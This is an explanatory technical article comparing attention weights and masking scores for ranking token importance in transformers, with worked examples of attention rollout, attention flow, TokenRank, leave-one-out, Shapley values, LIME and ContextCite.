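# Attention weights and masking scores as measures of token importance in transformers

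## What do attention weights and masking scores measure?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a prediction, such as the label "negative review" or the next token of a text. Researchers who want to know which input tokens drove a particular prediction commonly rank the tokens by attention weights or by masking scores. Attention weights are numbers the network computes while it combines information from different tokens. Masking scores measure how much the output changes when someone removes a token. The two are easy to confuse because both usually appear as text with some words highlighted more darkly than others, but they are quite different quantities.

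### Inside a transformer

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original transformer, built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used vectors with 512 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (six, in the half of that model that processed the source sentence). Each of those layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

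Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. The network adds the part's output to what was already there, and engineers call this a residual connection. Ignoring some rescaling, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a$ the output of the attention part and $f$ the output of the feed-forward part. Two things follow that matter for any ranking. A token's own content travels up the stack through the first term, and no attention weight records that. And after the first layer the vector at position 5 is no longer about token 5 alone, because it also holds whatever attention has brought in from elsewhere. An attention weight in a high layer therefore belongs to a position, and only loosely to the word that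 started out there.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, eight per layer in the original model. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value goes to the first. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

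$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector (64 in the original). Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large values would stall training. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become positive shares that sum to 1. For a single pair of positions this comes to

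$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the head's output at position $i$ is the sum of $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ over all positions $j$.

An attention weight is the share that position $j$'s value vector has in the average that one head, in one layer, computes for position $i$. For example, if three positions get scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head outputs 67% of the first value vector plus 24% of the second plus 9% of the third. The weights don't measure how long the value vectors are or what later layers do with the average.

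A model with six layers of eight heads produces 4,800 attention weights for a ten-token sentence. Measuring "the attention on a token" therefore requires choosing which weights to keep and how to combine them. In models that write text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the network sets the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Engineers also call this step masking, but it is part of the model's normal operation and is unrelated to masking scores.

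### Taking a token out

A masking score requires no access to the inside of the network. The simplest version is the leave-one-out score of token $i$ in a text $x$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$ and $f$ is some number read off the model's output. For a classifier, $f$ may be the probability of the predicted class. It may also be that class's logit, meaning the raw score before the final softmax. For generated text the usual choice is a log-probability. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, take the response the model has already written, remove a sentence from the context it was given, and compute how probable that same response is now. The model writes nothing new. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. (They also use "logit"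 for something else, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the response, and readers moving between papers have to watch for this.)

Within one text, choosing probability, log-probability or log-odds as $f$ does not change the leave-one-out order of the tokens, because all three rise and fall together and $f(x)$ is the same for every token. The raw logit can give a different order, since a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Across texts, the sizes of the scores are not comparable, because which score is larger can depend on $f$. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09 in probability, but they are about 0.10 and 0.18 in log-probability, and 2.40 and 0.36 in log-odds.

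A masking score is positive when the token supported the output and negative when the output became more probable without it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) was an early use of word erasure on text models, which at that time were recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. In one of its examples, a negative review begins "flat, but with a revelatory performance", and erasing "revelatory" made the correct negative label more likely. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discards the sign by adding up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities and halving the total, so a word that made the prediction less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

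To run a model "without token $i$", a researcher must choose whether to delete the token, replace it with a mask symbol or another word, or block attention to it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Leave-one-out specifies only the third choice, which is to remove each token individually and take the difference.

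### One run or two

An attention weight describes how one head mixed its inputs during a single run of the model. A masking score is calculated by comparing the outputs of two runs, so it doesn't show how the model got from input to output. A head's weights at each position are never negative and must sum to 1, which means some tokens receive weight even when none matters to the prediction. Masking scores can be negative, have no fixed total and can all be close to zero.

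A masking score also reflects more than the removal of one attention weight, because the network recomputes everything in the second run. With three positions weighted 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, deleting the third would raise the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27 even if nothing else changed, because the weights must sum to 1. In a real network, the queries, keys and values in later layers change as well.

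Attention weights also take less computation to obtain than masking scores, which is a large part of their appeal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) point out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that the model produces attention weights anyway while generating text, whereas each removal needs another pass through the network. For a context of 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 98 extra passes by sentence and thousands by token.

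### Why people took them for explanations

Attention came with an interpretation attached. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it in a recurrent translation model, where each French word the model produced had its own set of weights over the English sentence. The weights looked like a bilingual alignment. For "zone" the model put its weight on "Area", skipping over "European" and "Economic", just as a person matching up the two phrases would. The three researchers wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source position for generating the next word. (Each source vector in their model already held information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words nearby, so even there the match between weight and word was approximate.)

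Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". The idea was standard by 2022, when *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) called each weight "a direct indication" of relative importance. As the idea spread, some of the original caution was lost. Jain and Wallace quote Li and colleagues as saying that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", but leave out the rest of the sentence, which limits the claim to tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarisation. A sentiment classifier has no such alignment, and researchers have argued since 2019 over whether its attention explains anything.

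Removal is an older idea, which Covert and colleagues trace to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Under that method, if two cases are alike in every circumstance but one and their outcomes differ, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. Many researchers go further and define influence by removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, for example, say that tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. On that definition, a masking score can hardly be wrong about influence, at least for the particular removal it used, and an attention ranking can only be a way to estimate the same thing with less computation. Someone who wanted to know how the network arrived at its output, and through which heads, would be less willing to accept the definition.

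### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards for judging explanations, which apply to either ranking and which earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Because nobody can observe that process in full and compare the explanation with it, most tests check only whether the explanation matches what the output depended on.

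Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that helps users even though its explanations don't reflect what the model did. The system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement of an explanation nor the user's success with it can measure faithfulness. They worry most about settings like a court, where a judge might take a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real grounds.

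An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a medical classifier has learned to rely on the hospital's letterhead, a faithful explanation would highlight the letterhead. A doctor would find this absurd, which is useful because it would reveal a flaw in the classifier. The same distinction applies to generated text, where Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues separate sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, there may well be no source that supports the statement, but a search for causes should find the misread sentence.

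Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so there is always some input on which it fails.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

Two widely used measures of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens. Then

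$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.55 when a researcher removes the top-ranked tokens, and 0.84 when only those tokens remain. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and higher is better because removing tokens that matter should lower the probability. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite, because the tokens that matter should be nearly enough to produce the original probability. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the top-ranked tokens.

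A ranking can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a review says "terrible" twice and the ranking picks out only one of the two, that word alone may be enough to produce the prediction, so sufficiency looks good. But removing it leaves the other "terrible" in place, so comprehensiveness is near zero.

Both measures need a cut-off, because a ranking doesn't show where the important tokens end. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset or average over cut-offs of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also report the result for a random ordering for comparison. Comprehensiveness is a masking score for a group of tokens instead of one. If comprehensiveness and leave-one-out remove tokens in the same way, no ranking can score higher than leave-one-out at a cut-off of one token, because leave-one-out ranks tokens by the same fall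 that comprehensiveness measures. Critics also object that texts with most words missing look nothing like the texts the model was trained on.

Two rankings of the same tokens can be compared with Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho or top-k overlap. Kendall's tau is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on the tokens' ranks instead of their scores. Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and are near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Top-k overlap is the share of the first $k$ tokens that the two lists have in common. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists together, which gives a lower figure when the lists partly overlap. For example,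 two top-3 lists that share two tokens score 2/4 instead of 2/3.

Suppose attention ranks four tokens as "waste", "boring", "film", "the", and masking swaps the first two. Five of the six pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Rho is 0.80. The top-2 overlap is complete, but the top-1 overlap is zero. Swapping "film" and "the" instead would give the same tau and rho, although the order of the lowest-ranked tokens rarely matters. In long texts, most tokens have masking scores close to zero and their order is largely noise, so two rankings can share all their top tokens and still have a low tau.

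A masking ranking also depends on whether the scores keep their sign. A word that pushed strongly against the prediction ranks at the bottom by signed score but near the top by absolute value. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention ranking can't show that such a word opposed the prediction.

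## How do researchers rank tokens by attention?

For a given text, each attention head in each layer produces a square matrix of weights. Row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives out, and column $j$ holds the weights that position $j$ receives. To reduce these matrices to one number per token, researchers must choose which rows, layers and heads to use. There is no standard method, and reasonable choices can rank different tokens first.

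### Whose attention to read

Text classifiers such as BERT, in which every position can attend to every other, add a special classification token to the text and make the prediction from its final vector. The obvious way to rank the other tokens is to read that token's row of the attention matrix, which shows how strongly it attends to each of them. Another way is to use how the ordinary tokens attend to each other. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) weight the attention by gradients and then build one score each way.

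A text-generating model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so researchers often use the last row of the attention matrix. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) averages the attention weights from the last token of a question to each record in a list, and uses the result as a sign of whether the model has found the right record.

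A single row of attention weights tends to favour nearby tokens. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B, the current token and its closest neighbours receive noticeably more attention than tokens slightly further back. The first few tokens of a text also often receive a lot of attention. *Speculative Prefill* (2025) tries to dilute both effects by having a helper model write several more tokens and averaging the attention they give to the prompt. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a separate ranking for each token the model generates, which makes sense if different parts of an answer depend on different parts of the prompt.

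The remaining option is to sum each column over all rows, which gives the total attention each token receives. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, do this in BERT-type classifiers to find trigger words planted by an attacker. They average the attention matrices across all heads and layers, then sum each column. Since each of the $n$ rows sums to 1, the $n$ column sums always average 1, so a token with a score of 3 receives three times the average attention. The drawback is that a column sum includes attention from positions that have little to do with the prediction.

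### Position bias in attention received

In a left-to-right model, column sums also favour early tokens, for two reasons given by He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *ZipCache*. An early token has more weights to add up, because more positions can attend to it, and some of those weights come from short rows, where fewer tokens share the total of 1. The first position can attend only to itself, so the first token gets a weight of 1 from that row and more from later rows. The last token gets only one weight, which is always less than 1.

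He and colleagues wanted to know which tokens' stored keys and values a model could keep at lower precision to save memory. Their remedy is to divide each column sum by the number of positions that can see the token:

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}}{\#\{i : i \ge j\}}$$

They tried both versions on a LLaMA3-8B prompt made of worked maths problems followed by a new question. Column sums gave the question low scores, although it is the part the model has to answer, and the averages gave it high ones. On a set of school maths problems, the compressed model got 53.75% right, compared with 35.48% for an earlier system that used column sums and 55.88% with no compression. (The two systems also round the stored numbers differently, so the better score may not account for the whole gap.)

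*KVpop* (2026) uses the same kind of correction in a newer compression method. The method works with logarithms, so it subtracts the log of the number of later positions that can attend to the token.

Dividing each token's column sum by the number of weights in it corrects for early tokens having more weights, but not for short rows having larger weights because they cover fewer tokens. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head spreads each row's attention evenly over the tokens that row covers. The column sum is then about 7.5 for the first token and 0.001 for the last. Division gives 0.0075 and 0.001, so the first token still scores 7.5 times as much as the last even though the head has no preference. Multiplying each row by the number of tokens it covers before averaging would make the scores equal in this case.

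Column sums favour early tokens in causal models because more tokens can attend to them, but a model's uneven attention can outweigh this effect. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) summed columns in LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models and found a bias towards the end of the text.

### Which layers and heads

In the first layer, each position still holds only its own token, but the model has done little with the text. The last layer is closest to the prediction, but its positions hold mixtures of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema, whose methods come next, saw this in 2020 in a small six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, where the raw weights were nearly uniform above the third layer. Averaging over layers avoids picking one, but it doesn't undo the mixing.

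To combine weights across heads, researchers usually take the mean or the maximum. Suppose three heads give token A weights of 0.9, 0 and 0, and give token B 0.4 each. The mean ranks B first (0.4 against 0.3), while the maximum ranks A first (0.9 against 0.4). The maximum makes sense if heads specialise and a high weight from one head is enough to make a token important, but it also lets one irrelevant head determine the ranking. *Speculative Prefill* takes the maximum over both heads and layers, and averages only over the extra tokens. *KVCompose* (2025), another method for compressing stored keys and values, scores tokens separately for each head and then adds the mean over all heads. Without the mean, the scores varied more from head to head and the compressed model was less accurate.

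Another approach is to use only some of the heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ranks whole sentences in the long step-by-step reasoning that some language models write before answering. It looks for "receiver heads", which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes as repeatedly attending to the same few sentences, often from much later in the text. These heads are more common in late layers and are identified by their kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. A sentence's score is the attention it receives from sentences several steps later, averaged over the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis. Choosing heads because they concentrate on a few sentences more or less guarantees that a few sentences will score well above the others, so that gap is not evidence that the answer depended on them.

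### Attention rollout

The methods so far ignore that layers run in sequence. If position 3 attends to position 2 in layer 2, and position 2 had already taken in much of the information from token 1 in layer 1, then some of that attention should be credited to token 1. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input.

Attention rollout starts by averaging the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix $W$ per layer. To account for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result to make the rows sum to 1 again:

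$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

They then multiply these matrices from the top layer down to the first:

$$\tilde A = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $\tilde A$ sums over all paths from an input token to a position in the top layer, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a left-to-right model has two layers and reads three tokens. Its attention rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in layer 1, and (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in layer 2. The model predicts from position 3, so ranking tokens by the last layer alone puts token 2 first, with a weight of 0.6.

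For rollout, the third row of layer 2 becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) after mixing in the residual. The rows of layer 1 become (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.25, 0.15, 0.6). Position 3 therefore takes 0.1 of the first of these rows, 0.3 of the second and 0.6 of the third:

- Token 1: 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.34
- Token 2: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.30
- Token 3: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Token 2 now ranks last because some of the attention that position 2 received went to information from token 1. Token 3 gained because the residual connection carries its content directly to the next layer.

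The result depends heavily on the half weight. Without the residual, it is (0.66, 0.30, 0.04) and token 1 comes first. If attention made up a fifth of each layer's mixture instead of half, the result would be about (0.14, 0.16, 0.71), with token 2 ahead of token 1. Abnar and Zuidema use one half because they treat the old vector and the attention output as equally important in every layer, which is a simplification. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward parts and the size of the value vectors.

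### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. An input token's score is the largest total flow between it and the chosen position in the top layer.

In the example, token 1 can be reached through position 1 (0.1), position 2 (the smaller of 0.3 and 0.3) and position 3 (the smaller of 0.6 and 0.25), for a total of 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 for token 2 and 0.60 for token 3. Addition works here only because the routes share no pipes. In deeper models they do, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

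| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Product without residual | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Flow | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The four methods produce four different token rankings from the same attention weights. The flow scores don't sum to 1, because flow is computed separately for each token and can reuse the same capacity each time.

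Abnar and Zuidema found that, in their small classifier, rollout and flow both agreed with masking scores better than last-layer attention did. Flow takes much more computation, though. They estimate that rollout takes on the order of $dn^2$ operations and flow $d^2n^4$, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

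### Rollout in deep left-to-right models

Abnar and Zuidema tested models in which every position could see the whole text. They warned that both methods would be biased towards the first tokens in left-to-right models, where users should first correct for how many tokens each position can see.

The bias gets worse with depth. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if one multiplies left-to-right attention matrices without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 1 for every position as the number of layers grows. The proof assumes that the model's weight matrices stay within bounds. This happens because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every later position passes some of its share to the first token in each layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so it never passes any back.

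*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works out the case where attention is perfectly even and there is no residual. With one layer, all tokens have the same influence on the last position. With $H$ layers, a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through the text has influence

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the sequence gets a rollout score about 4.6 times the average, and a token halfway through gets about 0.7 times the average. So rollout can rank early tokens highly even when the model's heads have no preference for them.

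Adding the residual at a fixed half weight slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) show that under similar assumptions, any fixed share for attention still puts all the weight on the first token in the limit of infinite depth. At realistic depths, the drift depends on the size of the share, so they estimate it separately for each layer from the vectors the model computes as it runs. For models with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent token positions, they also include value vectors. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the rollout profile and the measured influence of each position was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.09 for their method. Rollout with the fixed half weight did about as badly as attention alone. Because these profiles are averages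 over many texts, they are better evidence that the method identifies which positions matter in general than that it finds the right words in a particular prompt.

Researchers have also modified or replaced rollout. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) uses rollout for models that process video and text, but gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the video and changes the normalisation.

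Lan and colleagues argue that rollout, which adds up routes, collects very many weak signals in a deep model and highlights too many tokens. Their score, MACS, uses only direct attention from the newest position. If some of that attention goes to tokens the model has already generated, MACS spreads it evenly over the prompt. It then takes the maximum over heads in each layer, computes 0.8 times that maximum plus 0.2, and multiplies the results across layers, so tokens that receive consistently strong attention score highest. The 0.2 keeps a single layer with no attention from reducing a token's score to zero. A token with a maximum of 0.5 in every layer gets a factor of 0.6 per layer, and a token with no attention gets 0.2, so after ten layers the first token's score is 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000, times the second's.

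They compared rollout and MACS on 350 reading-comprehension questions with Llama 3.1-8B, checking how highly each method ranked the words of the correct answer in the passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rollout scored 0.147, a random ranking 0.113 and MACS 0.601. They counted only the best-scoring generation step for each question, which raises every method's score somewhat. Finding the answer words is also closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, but rollout barely beats chance at it, so it is hard to recommend for models of this kind.

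### TokenRank

In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) trace indirect attention within a single attention matrix. Each row is non-negative and sums to 1, so they can treat the matrix as a Markov chain, a process that jumps randomly between states with fixed probabilities. The states are tokens, and the probability of jumping from token $i$ to token $j$ is the attention weight $A_{ij}$.

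In these terms, a row of the matrix shows where the process is likely to be one jump after leaving token $i$. A column sum, divided by $n$, shows where it is likely to be one jump after starting from a random token. TokenRank lets the process run on until the probabilities settle, which gives a vector $v$ with

$$v^{\top} = v^{\top}A$$

A token scores highly if high-scoring tokens attend to it. Google's PageRank applied the same idea to web pages and links. TokenRank uses PageRank's adjustment to guarantee a single solution, so the process of moving from token to token occasionally jumps to a random one. Mixing in the residual connection, as rollout does, doesn't change the final vector, because it only makes the process stay on the same token more often.

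Erel and colleagues tested the rankings by masking tokens in image transformers, where each token is a small patch of the picture. Using 5,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, they blocked attention to more and more of the top-ranked patches and recorded how fast classification accuracy fell. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for four families of models. A smaller area indicates a better ranking, since removing important patches should hurt accuracy quickly.

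| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Attention to the centre patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Classification token | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Column sum | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank comes first in every column, but its lead over the next best method is only 0.01 except on DINOv2. All the attention rankings are far better than random. One limit of the test is that Erel and colleagues blocked attention only in the first half of the layers, so later layers could still attend to the "masked" patches. Another is that they never masked the classification token, which ranked first in almost every head and whose removal made accuracy collapse.

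They also propose weighting heads in the average based on the second-largest eigenvalue of each head's matrix, which measures how slowly the chain settles. In one example the value was 0.44 for a real image and 0.16 for random pixels, and they suspect that slower chains carry more information. In their test of separating objects from backgrounds, the weighting raised accuracy only from 84.00% to 84.12%.

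I would not expect TokenRank to carry over to left-to-right language models without changes.

With causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself, so the chain never leaves it after arriving, and the final vector puts all its weight on token 1. Random jumps reduce this effect only a little. For the layer 2 matrix in the example above, with a random jump 15% of the time, TokenRank gives about (0.83, 0.11, 0.06). A model also applies each attention matrix only once, so the chain's long-run behaviour doesn't correspond to anything the network computes.

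### When the weights are missing

All of these methods need the attention weights, which many systems never store. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each head has a matrix of 16.8 million weights. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, processes this matrix in blocks and discards the weights as it goes. Researchers can obtain the weights by running the model with ordinary attention, but this takes considerably more memory and time.

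Researchers often need only a few rows of the attention matrix. The last position's weights depend on its own query and the keys of all positions, so recomputing that row separately takes little computation, and FlashAttention can handle the rest. For column averages, He and colleagues recompute the rows of a sample of "probe" positions. They compared 10% samples by the accuracy of the compressed LLaMA3-8B model on maths problems. Using every row gave 52.54%, a mixture of recent and random positions 52.08%, recent positions alone 51.10%, and random positions alone 47.46%. *ZipVL* (2024), which works on models that take images and text, uses 64 recent and 64 random positions. Sampling doesn't help with rollout, which needs every row in the layers below the top one.

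Some newer language models are hybrids, which use softmax attention in some layers and linear attention in others. A linear-attention layer replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed or learned function. This lets the layer keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each query with every key, so it has no attention matrix to save. In the simplest version, one can still work out the weights it implies:

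$$w_{ij}=\frac{\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_m)}$$

If $\phi$ is never negative, a linear layer's implied weights behave like ordinary attention weights. But many versions drop the denominator or let the layer fade and overwrite parts of its summary. The implied weights then depend on the tokens in between as well, and they may be negative or fail to sum to 1, which breaks the assumptions behind rollout and TokenRank. Ranking tokens from the softmax layers alone is easier, but it misses any information the linear layers carried between positions. Masking scores avoid the problem because they need only the model's output.

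## How do researchers rank tokens by masking?

The simplest way to rank tokens by masking is to use leave-one-out scores. Researchers have looked for other methods partly because leave-one-out requires one extra run of the model per token and, more seriously, because it can assign almost no importance to the words a prediction depends on.

### Redundant words

Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "lifeless". A classifier assigns the label "negative" a probability of 0.95 with both words present, 0.94 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. Each word's leave-one-out score is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, so a comma with a score of 0.02 would rank above both words. Yet removing both words lowers the probability by 0.45, to 0.50.

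Leave-one-out can also overstate the combined importance of words. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.90 when "not" and "good" are both present, and 0.50 when one or both are missing. Each word scores 0.40, so the scores add up to 0.80, although removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.40.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the joint effect among the words so that their scores add up to it. For the film review, we remove both negative words, put them back one at a time, and credit each with the rise it causes. Whichever word goes in first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.94, and the other raises it to 0.95. "Dull" gets 0.44 in one order and 0.01 in the other, which average to 0.225. "Lifeless" gets the same, so the two scores sum to 0.45. The same method gives "not" and "good" 0.20 each.

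With $d$ tokens, the average covers every order in which the tokens could return:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ is a set of tokens that doesn't contain token $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

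The Shapley value measures something different from the leave-one-out score and is not a corrected version of it, because no single removal from the full review changes the probability by 0.225. Leave-one-out is better suited to checking whether the classifier would still have chosen "negative" without "dull", and it correctly indicates that the classifier would. For listing the words behind the prediction, Shapley values are more useful.

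Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. That takes about a million runs for 20 tokens and about $3\times10^{29}$ for a context of 98 sentences, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### Fitting a surrogate to random maskings

If random groups of tokens go missing, redundant words will sometimes disappear together, and their joint effect will show up in the output. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, builds on this. It masks many random subsets of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results:

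$$\hat g(v)=b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if token $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. The weights $w_i$ serve as the tokens' scores.

The two negative words in the film review can be masked in only four ways. An ordinary least-squares fit gives each word a weight of 0.225, the same as its Shapley value, though fitted weights and Shapley values usually differ when there are more than two words. The fit is not very good, because it predicts a probability of 0.61 with neither word, 0.83 with one and 1.06 with both, and the last is above the maximum of 1.

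ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues built for language models, fits the log-odds of the response instead, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. In the review, the predicted probabilities are then 0.65, 0.89 and 0.97. All three are possible, but the second word still appears to add about 0.08, when it really adds 0.01. This error remains because a linear model can't represent two words when either one is enough.

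Surrogate methods also differ in which maskings count most. LIME gives more weight to maskings close to the original text. If that weighting left almost nothing on the case where both negative words are gone, the fitted scores would fall back to 0.01 each, and LIME would have the same trouble as leave-one-out. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, is LIME with this particular weight for a masking that keeps $|v|$ of $d$ tokens:

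$$\pi(v)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is masked, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly in those two cases. For a context of 98 sentences, the maskings that remove one sentence have about 25 times the total weight of those that remove exactly half.

ContextCite weights all maskings equally and keeps each sentence with a probability of one half. In a 98-sentence context, this leaves between 35 and 63 sentences in nearly every masking. Its scores therefore mostly measure what a sentence contributes when about half the context is missing, whereas leave-one-out measures what it contributes to the full context. In a comparison by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removing the sources picked out by ContextCite's weighting hurt the response more than removing those picked out by Kernel SHAP's, especially when there were few maskings.

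### The number of runs

Fitting 98 weights would normally take at least 98 maskings, but ContextCite used 32 in one example of that size. It fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that condition on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, and they usually found only a few relevant sentences.

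In theory, the number of maskings needed grows with $k\log d$, where $k$ is the number of relevant sentences and $d$ is the total number of sentences. If the number of relevant sentences stayed the same, a context of 980 sentences would need only about one and a half times as many maskings as one of 98.

| Method | Extra runs for 98 sentences |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 98 |
| ContextCite | 32 in the example, up to 256 in tests |
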